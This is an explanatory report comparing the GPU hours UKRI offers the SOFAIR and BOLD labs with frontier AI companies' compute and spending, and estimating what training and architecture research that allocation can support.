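The 2 million GPU hours a year that UKRI offered one lab would keep 228 GPUs running all year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Roughly half served its customers, and the rest, left for research, was nearly 4,000 times what the lab would have. The gap is much narrower per researcher. Relative to spending on staff and other costs, the lab's compute is not far below OpenAI's.

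### Chips

In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the site at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. That many GPUs would use up one lab's annual hours in about nine hours:

2,000,000 ÷ 220,000 ≈ 9.1 hours.

Isambard-AI's GPUs are all H100s, while Colossus 1 has a mixture. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, listed H100s, H200s and GB200s, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. The best breakdown is in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), which estimates 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s (the GPU inside a GB200). Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an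 H100 but has more memory, and a B200 is about two and a half times as fast. In H100-equivalents, Colossus 1 therefore has

150,000 + 50,000 + (30,000 × 2.53) ≈ 276,000.

At that size, Colossus 1 would use up the lab's annual allocation in a little over seven hours, and all 12 million hours of the six-year offer in less than two days. It is about 50 times the size of Isambard-AI. The bigger machine that Bristol's operators want to build would only partly narrow the gap. Olson reports that they have secured ten times as much electrical power for it, which would be about 50 megawatts, compared with the 340 megawatts that the computers at Colossus 1 can draw.

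Anthropic also gets compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI has estimated the total capacity that five frontier companies were using in December 2025:

| Company | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Time to use one lab's annual hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 69 minutes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 76 minutes |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 1 hour 41 minutes |
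| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 2 hours |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 3 hours 15 minutes |

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch worked out how many chips that would power from the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bills gave almost the same answer, 1.64 million chips. The Anthropic figure is less reliable because it relies mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch had to guess how the parent company divides its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). These uncertainties don't affect the comparison much, because even the bottom of the lowest range is more than 2,000 times one lab's 228 GPUs.

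The figures are also a year old, and the companies have kept growing. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

The main limitation of a chip count is that it doesn't show what the chips are used for. Anthropic said that Colossus 1 would directly improve capacity for Claude subscribers, so the nine-hour comparison is between a research grant and a data centre that Anthropic rented largely to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by peak 8-bit speed alone, so the counts also don't reflect the networks connecting the chips.

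### Training computation

Another way to measure the offer is by the largest training run it would allow. At Isambard-AI's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations a second per GPU, and at 40% efficiency, one year's hours give

2,000,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Six years would give about 1.7 × 10²⁵.

The 40% is a little generous. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15% to 35% for two Chinese companies, whose chips have the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. It assumed less for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards good attempts, because generating the attempts takes much of the time. At 15%, a year's hours would give 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training in 8-bit could in principle double the total at 40%, to 5.7 × 10²⁴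 FLOP. The realistic range is therefore about 1 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the table uses 2.8 × 10²⁴.

| Model | Year | Estimated training FLOP | Years of one lab's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 2024 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 0.4 to 3.5 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2024 | 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 to 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 4 to 35 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | 18 to 70 |
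| Grok 4 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 175 |

All these estimates come from Epoch AI, which has to infer the numbers because companies rarely publish them. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet spans a ninefold range, even though it started from Anthropic's comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

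Grok 4's training run is the largest that Epoch AI knows of. The whole of Isambard-AI, running continuously at 40% efficiency, would take more than seven years to match it.

The largest runs of 2026 were probably bigger, though it is uncertain by how much. Epoch finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, they would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. For comparison, Colossus 1 could do about 0.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit or 1.7 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit in 90 days at 40% efficiency, and several companies have more capacity than that. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP therefore looks well within these companies' reach, but it would take one lab about 350 years.

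OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Over the same period, its spending on compute for research and development (R&D) rose from about $5 billion a year to a projected $9 billion. The size of one training run can therefore be a misleading guide to how much compute a company needed to develop a model.

The comparison also assumes that a lab would use a year's hours on a single model, leaving none for other experiments. When Olson raised the gap with Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the Bristol centre, he replied, "You can still build something that's good enough." Olson gives the example of a bank that wants to summarise internal reports. McIntosh-Smith's answer is less reassuring for a research lab, because an idea that works in a small model may not work in a large one, and the lab couldn't test it at the size companies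 use.

### Capital spending

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Their combined total is up to $740 billion (£556 billion). If each of the two UK labs gets 2 million GPU hours a year, their cash and compute together are worth about £18 million a year at October 2026 rental prices, equal to about 17 minutes of the four companies' planned spending.

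This comparison is a poor one because much of the companies' equipment serves customers and has little to do with AI research. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, whose customers include other AI companies such as Anthropic. Meta said early in 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes the systems that choose posts and adverts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a third of what Nvidia alone had sold by then.

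Capital spending also pays for land, buildings and chips that will last for years, while a GPU hour can be used only once. The four companies' totals exclude Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent nearly all their compute.

A company's yearly spending on compute is a closer match, and Anthropic's is now public because the company is preparing to sell shares. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At the third-quarter rate, renting one lab's annual hours would cost about as much as Anthropic spends in an hour and a quarter.

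Anthropic's accounts also show the value of a long-term compute supply. The company attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to compute bought at short notice, which costs it much more than compute under multi-year contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It has now committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. The UK labs get their compute hours free, whatever happens to rental prices.

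### What companies spend on research

Even Anthropic's compute bill covers both research and serving customers. A fairer comparison would count only R&D, and ideally only experiments, because UKRI wants the labs to do that kind of work.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and nearly $2 billion on running its models for users. The R&D figure combines a reported $3 billion for training with $2 billion for research. The $2 billion for research is partly a guess, because OpenAI's accounts spread that cost over several years and Epoch assumed that meant two. The underlying documents also included forecasts for the last months of 2024.

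Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of models OpenAI released. The rest covered smaller trial runs, generating training data, basic research and models that were never released. Denain and Wu looked for the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had published their R&D compute spending before selling shares in Hong Kong.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share for final training | Everything else | Everything else, compared with one lab's year |
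|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion | 1,130 times |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million | 47 times |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million | 27 times |

The last column assumes $2 per GPU hour, which is within the range that Denain and Wu used. MiniMax's share for final training is uncertain because they estimate that about 40% of its training compute went to one video model, whose cost they could only guess. Without its video models, the share falls to about 12%, which would leave more for experiments.

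MiniMax is probably the most useful comparison for the UK. Its R&D compute budget was about a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's, but the part spent on experiments rather than final training would have been enough to rent nearly 55 million GPU hours. That is more than the 47.7 million that Isambard-AI, the UK's largest public AI machine, can provide to all its users in a year.

These comparisons measure spending, and Denain and Wu warn that experiments use GPUs less efficiently than a final training run. Jobs fail, and chips sit idle while researchers look for mistakes. This lowers output per GPU hour for both the companies and a university lab, so it doesn't close the gap.

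OpenAI has since grown a lot. In 2025 it spent about $8 billion on R&D compute, half its total compute spending, and Epoch estimates the research share of its chips at around 900,000 H100-equivalents. If a tenth of those were still used for final training runs, about 810,000 were left for everything else, or some 3,500 times one lab's 228.

Companies experiment so much because mistakes in a large run are expensive. As Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Much of this work presumably aims to find better ways to train the company's next product. UKRI has told the UK labs to avoid areas that companies already emphasise, so the labs don't have to run as many experiments as companies do. But they still depend on companies with thousands of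 times more research compute continuing not to pursue the same ideas.

### Compute per researcher

A company's total compute can overstate its advantage over the UK lab, because far more people share the company's chips. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has promised Meta's AI lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", which suggests that companies use this measure to recruit.

Compute per researcher can only be estimated, because the share of staff who do research at private AI companies is not public. OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. If between 1,000 and 5,000 people shared OpenAI's 900,000 research H100-equivalents, each had 180 to 900. BOLD advertised for up to 12 fellows, and UKRI's training grant is for at least 10 doctoral students. With senior academics and engineers, a lab might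 have 25 to 50 people using its compute, or 5 to 9 GPUs each.

On these assumptions, an OpenAI researcher has 20 to 200 times as much compute as a researcher at a UK lab. This difference is much smaller than the 4,000-fold difference in total compute.

Spending is a more precise measure of the balance between compute and people. The table uses Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 spending by Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai to compare what each company spent on R&D compute with what it spent on everything except compute. For the lab, the table values the first 3 million GPU hours at October prices. The lab's other costs are the full cost of the first research grant, including the university's share, and a quarter of the six-year training grant.

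| | R&D compute | Staff and other costs | Compute for every 1 spent on other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $120 million | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion | 1.4 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $134 million | 1.1 |
| One UK lab, first 18 months | £6.2 million | £8.0 million | 0.8 |

The lab has the lowest ratio, but only by a little. If AMD provides the £5 million of compute it has discussed with BOLD, BOLD's ratio would rise to 1.4, the same as Anthropic's. UKRI's mix of cash and compute therefore looks reasonable for an AI research organisation, and the labs are short of compute mainly because they are small.

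The ratio somewhat overstates how well the labs compare with companies. Companies' other costs include sales and office staff as well as researchers, and they pay researchers far more than universities do, so a pound of salary supports more people at a lab. Large companies also rent GPUs for less than the October price used for the lab, so they get more hours for the same money. These differences help explain why the labs can look nearly equal to companies by spending but have far less compute per person.

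The compute gap between the lab and private AI companies will probably widen. Epoch finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while UKRI's offer stays at 2 million GPU hours a year. If the lab attracted more researchers, each would have fewer GPU hours unless UKRI or a company provided more.

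## What the two labs can research with this much compute

A year's allocation of 2 million GPU hours would cover about 40 research projects with small language models, or train one model with 32 billion weights, with some hours left over. That is plenty for inventing and testing new methods, which is what UKRI asked the labs to do, but too little to show that a new method still works on models of the size companies now train. Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters.

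### The two research programmes

SOFAIR works mainly on architecture, the pattern of calculations that connects a model's weights. Nearly all large language models use the Transformer, an architecture that compares each word-piece with others in the passage to work out its meaning in context. According to UKRI, David Barber's team will include mathematicians, statisticians and neuroscientists as well as computer scientists. They will look for new architectures and release the resulting models as open source. The University of Edinburgh, one of the partners, expects the technology to run on widely available hardware, including consumer computers.

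A model small enough to run on a laptop can still take a lot of compute to train. At four bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) measured the training speed of a model this size on GH200 superchips, the kind in Isambard-AI, at 4,900 to 5,500 word-pieces a second per GPU. At that speed, training on 15 trillion word-pieces, a typical amount for a recent open model, would take about 800,000 GPU hours, or 40% of SOFAIR's hours for a year.

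Other work towards the same goal needs very little compute. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) looked at how to train models whose weights take up only a few bits each. It covered 1,345 combinations of settings, all on models with fewer than 100 million weights, and used about 2,020 H100 hours on a public supercomputer in Barcelona. One lab could run nearly 1,000 studies of that size in a year.

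BOLD, led by Jakob Foerster, studies how AI systems learn. The University of Oxford describes three lines of research. The first is a search for alternatives to backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to change each weight in a neural network during training. After the network makes a prediction, backpropagation goes backwards through it to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. This requires keeping many intermediate results in memory. An alternative might need less memory, computation and energy.

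BOLD's second line of research is AI that works with people, for example as a "co-scientist" that suggests ideas and helps test them. The third is robots that learn from limited data using their onboard computing power. According to Ntumba, Antoine Cully, a robotics specialist, leads Imperial's part in the lab.

Even robots that run on small computers can need a supercomputer during development, because researchers often train and test them in simulation first. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) reports 30 training runs of robot-control models that took about 14,000 hours in total on older A100 chips. That excludes testing, where each set of 500 attempts typically took four GPUs nearly six hours. One lab's yearly hours would cover the training for more than 140 such projects.

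### How BOLD's hours divide among its researchers

Applicants had to give UKRI a plan for using the compute, but neither lab appears to have published one. Samson Donick, a doctoral student who helped to find industry support for BOLD, said that its researchers would rapidly test many early ideas and scale up the most promising. AMD's planned support will follow the same order, starting with broad exploratory experiments, according to ITPro.

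The University of Oxford's advert for BOLD fellows confirms that the 3 million hours on Isambard-AI are for the first 18 months, the same terms that UKRI offered a single lab in March. It also says that the 5,000 H100-equivalents BOLD hopes for would come from government and industry combined.

According to the same advert, BOLD brings together more than 80 researchers. If 80 people shared its GPU hours equally, each would get 25,000 a year, enough to run slightly under three GPUs continuously. If only the 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students of the first intake shared them, each could run between seven and eight GPUs continuously.

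Three GPUs each is not a big improvement on what academics usually have. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academics in April 2024 and found that a typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so its sample may not be representative. The four GPUs were also for one experiment, while BOLD's three would run all year. But a lab that divided its 2 million GPU hours equally would waste much of the benefit of having so many.

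Pooling compute lets one team use several hundred GPUs for a week while most of the lab is writing code or analysing results. BOLD has merged five research groups from three universities, and the University of Oxford says the aim is to tackle questions that a single professor's group cannot.

### What published models cost to train

The closest guide to training a model on Isambard-AI is Apertus, an open language model that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained on the similar Alps system. According to *Apertus* (2025), the version with 70 billion weights took about 6 million GPU hours and 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training one such model would use three years of one lab's allocation, or half of the six-year offer.

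Olmo 3, from the American non-profit institute Ai2, is a more realistic size. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the version with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or 1.4 million GPU hours, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. Ai2 then spent another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or 113,000 GPU hours, improving it.

*Olmo 3* also reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, cost $5.576 million in computing time on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At $2 an hour, that is about 2.8 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best open models when it came out but is now far behind.

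At the smaller end, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion weights took about 575,000 H100 hours on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. That was roughly 5% of what the machine's H100s can supply in a year, close to the share of Isambard-AI that UKRI offered one lab. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 hours, mostly on A100s. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model with about 2 billion weights that took 22,500 hours on RTX 5090s, Nvidia's chips for gaming PCs.

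| Model | Chip | GPU hours | Years of one lab's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Apertus*, 70 billion weights | GH200 | About 6 million | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | About 2.8 million | 1.4 |
| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion weights | H100 | About 1.4 million | 0.7 |
| Lucie, 7 billion weights | H100 | 575,000 | 0.3 |
| *EngGPT2* | Mostly A100 | 250,000 | 0.1 |
| *Puro-2B* | RTX 5090 | 22,500 | 0.01 |

The two smallest models would need fewer hours on Isambard-AI, because its GPUs are faster.

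These figures mostly leave out the experiments that come before a successful run. For version 1.5 of Apertus, Xu and colleagues trained the existing models further to understand images and sound. The main training took about 2 million GH200 hours, the amount UKRI offered one lab for a year, but the whole project had an allocation of 9 million.

Large training runs also need engineers. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus as the first achievement of its kind in academia at the scale of 70 billion weights. The supercomputing centre's staff first had to fix storage bottlenecks and stabilise the network. Even then, starting jobs, saving progress and recovering from failures made overall training of the larger version 1.5 model about 30% slower than its speed while running. For about two weeks, another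 project needed the entire machine, and the Apertus team could train only at night and at weekends. UKRI's right to give other work priority could affect a lab similarly.

### A worked example

*LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the data mix for training a language model, reports the compute used to train many small models, all on GH200s with standard software. The last column shows how many of each could be trained in 2 million hours.

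| Weights | Word-pieces of training data | GPU hours per model | Models in 2 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 billion | 0.2 | 10 million |
| 100 million | 3.2 billion | 1.7 | 1.2 million |
| 1 billion | 32 billion | 233 | 8,600 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1,700 | 1,200 |

For the smallest models, the limit is researchers' time, because no lab has ten million ideas to test. A real project uses models of different sizes. *LinMix* trained thousands of tiny models to find patterns, then a few dozen larger ones to check them. Its reported experiments took about 34,000 GPU hours, and the whole project took about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs. Two million GPU hours would cover 39 projects like it, about one for every two of BOLD's researchers.

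A lab that wanted to test its best ideas at larger sizes would do fewer of these. *Pythia* (2023) gives the cost of a ladder, a set of similar models at increasing sizes that shows whether a result holds as models grow. Its eight models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion weights and took 136,070 A100 hours. A lab could divide its year like this:

- 20 exploratory projects at 50,000 hours each: 1 million hours
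- three ladders like Pythia's: about 408,000 hours
- one model the size of Lucie: about 575,000 hours

This adds up to 1.98 million hours. The total slightly overestimates the hours needed for the ladders, which would take less time on Isambard-AI's faster chips, but it includes no spare hours for mistakes. The *Pythia* team trained two ladders, had to retrain both, and used 544,280 hours in total.

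A lab could instead use its whole year of compute to train one model. That would be enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as Apertus was trained on, or one with 8 billion parameters on 35 to 40 trillion.

### Why this may be enough

UKRI let applicants choose their research topics, but wrote in its call for applications that the advances AI needs "will not simply emerge from scaling models" and would come from research into the models' design. Foerster's argument that Britain can't outspend the largest companies also supports this kind of research, since a lab that copied those companies' methods with a tiny fraction of their compute would lag behind them.

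The best historical support is the Transformer. In 2017, researchers at Google trained the larger of the two original versions in three and a half days on eight GPUs. This took 672 GPU hours, less than three hours of one lab's average use. Within a few years, nearly every leading language model used the design.

Foerster's group at Oxford has written software that reduces the computing time needed for reinforcement learning experiments. Traditionally, an ordinary processor runs the game or simulated world in which a program learns, and the GPU sits idle much of the time. The group's software runs both the world and the learning program on the GPU, so researchers can run thousands of copies of the world at once and train many programs side by side. This suits simulations simple enough to rewrite for a GPU. It lets a lab with a fixed number of GPU hours run more experiments, as a larger grant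 would.

Most academic work also needs few GPUs at a time. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, predicted that few researchers would need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, but many would need four to eight. Such forecasts partly reflect how much compute researchers are used to having, and people with more might have asked different research questions. In the April 2024 survey, only 17% of academics said they trained language models of under a billion weights from scratch, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

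In *Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, a talk to AI engineers, Hooker (2026) argued that unequal access to GPUs restricts who can do frontier research, but that competitive smaller models and alternatives to brute-force training can let more people do it. She has a commercial interest in this argument, as she was also presenting her company's product for automated model training.

Survivorship bias weakens the historical case, because people remember the small experiments that succeeded. The Transformer shows that an important idea can start on eight GPUs, but not how many good ideas researchers dropped because the results looked ordinary at that scale.

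### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that small experiments can mislead. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach's team wanted to know which inventions accounted for the gain.

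The researchers first took a small Transformer and changed one component at a time, measuring how much computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient at this scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements overlap. A lab that tests ideas only one at a time will therefore tend to overestimate their combined effect.

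Next they compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word-piece at a time, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. If the trend held up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the team used as the typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the Transformer would be 352 times as efficient.

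The other big gain came from correcting how developers divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised favouring the larger model. Later work found that this advice was wrong, partly because their test models were too small. In 2022, a team at DeepMind showed that model size and the amount of data should grow in equal proportion. The two approaches perform almost the same at small sizes, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 compute budgets the correction cuts the amount needed by a factor of 3.7.

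Everything they could account for comes to about 3,360 times. The two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of it, measured in logarithms so that multiplied gains can be added:

log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 0.88.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones. They also warn that a major invention may look modest, or even do worse than existing methods, until somebody scales it up. This is a particular problem for SOFAIR, which could test a good architecture fairly but at too small a scale, and so reject it. New designs also compete with a Transformer that thousands of people have spent years tuning, so SOFAIR would have to use many of its hours finding good settings for each design.

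### How far the finding applies to the labs

The 352 figure is extrapolated from very small models, so it could be badly wrong. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in growth rates by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multiples are sensitive to that difference. They ran no experiments on training data and left out inventions after 2023, reinforcement learning, and models that reason at length before answering. The study is therefore more relevant to SOFAIR's work on architectures than to BOLD's work on robots.

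*Algorithmic progress in language models* had reached a different conclusion about scale. It fitted statistical models to past results and found that changes in how quickly performance improves with size had contributed very little. The direct experiments are more convincing on this point because better methods and bigger budgets arrived together over those years, which makes their effects hard to separate in historical data.

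*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scale but suggests a different reason for it. It illustrates the pattern with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is a model's capability, A is the quality of the algorithm and T is the training compute. Once A is larger than T, a better algorithm makes no difference until compute catches up. But developers may have ended up with algorithms of this kind because they were increasing their compute and looked for methods that suited it. If so, methods that work well on modest budgets may be relatively unexplored, and labs that look for them could have better odds than the history suggests. This is only a possible explanation, and it would take years of results from labs like these to test it.

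The labs are also not small by the standards of Gundlach's study. At the efficiency of the Apertus run, training a model with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP takes about 11,600 GPU hours, so one lab could train more than 170 such models in a year. With that much compute, a lab could easily see both of the large gains in the study. The Transformer's growing advantage was visible in models with under 30 million weights because the team compared several sizes. A lab that tests each of its best ideas at several model sizes has a good chance of noticing a method that improves with scale, even if the method is behind at the smallest sizes.

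A ladder of progressively larger models gives evidence only up to the size of its largest model. Each lab has enough compute for several ladders that reach about 12 billion weights, and perhaps one model above that. The largest company runs use well over a hundred times a lab's yearly computation, so SOFAIR and BOLD could not observe a gain or failure that first appears at that scale.

The 5,000 H100-equivalents that BOLD hopes for would allow much larger tests. Running all year at Apertus's efficiency, they would provide about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's estimated range for OpenAI's GPT-4o. SOFAIR does not appear to have announced a similar target. Because both labs plan to release their work openly, a company could run the large-scale tests for them, but it would not have to publish the results.
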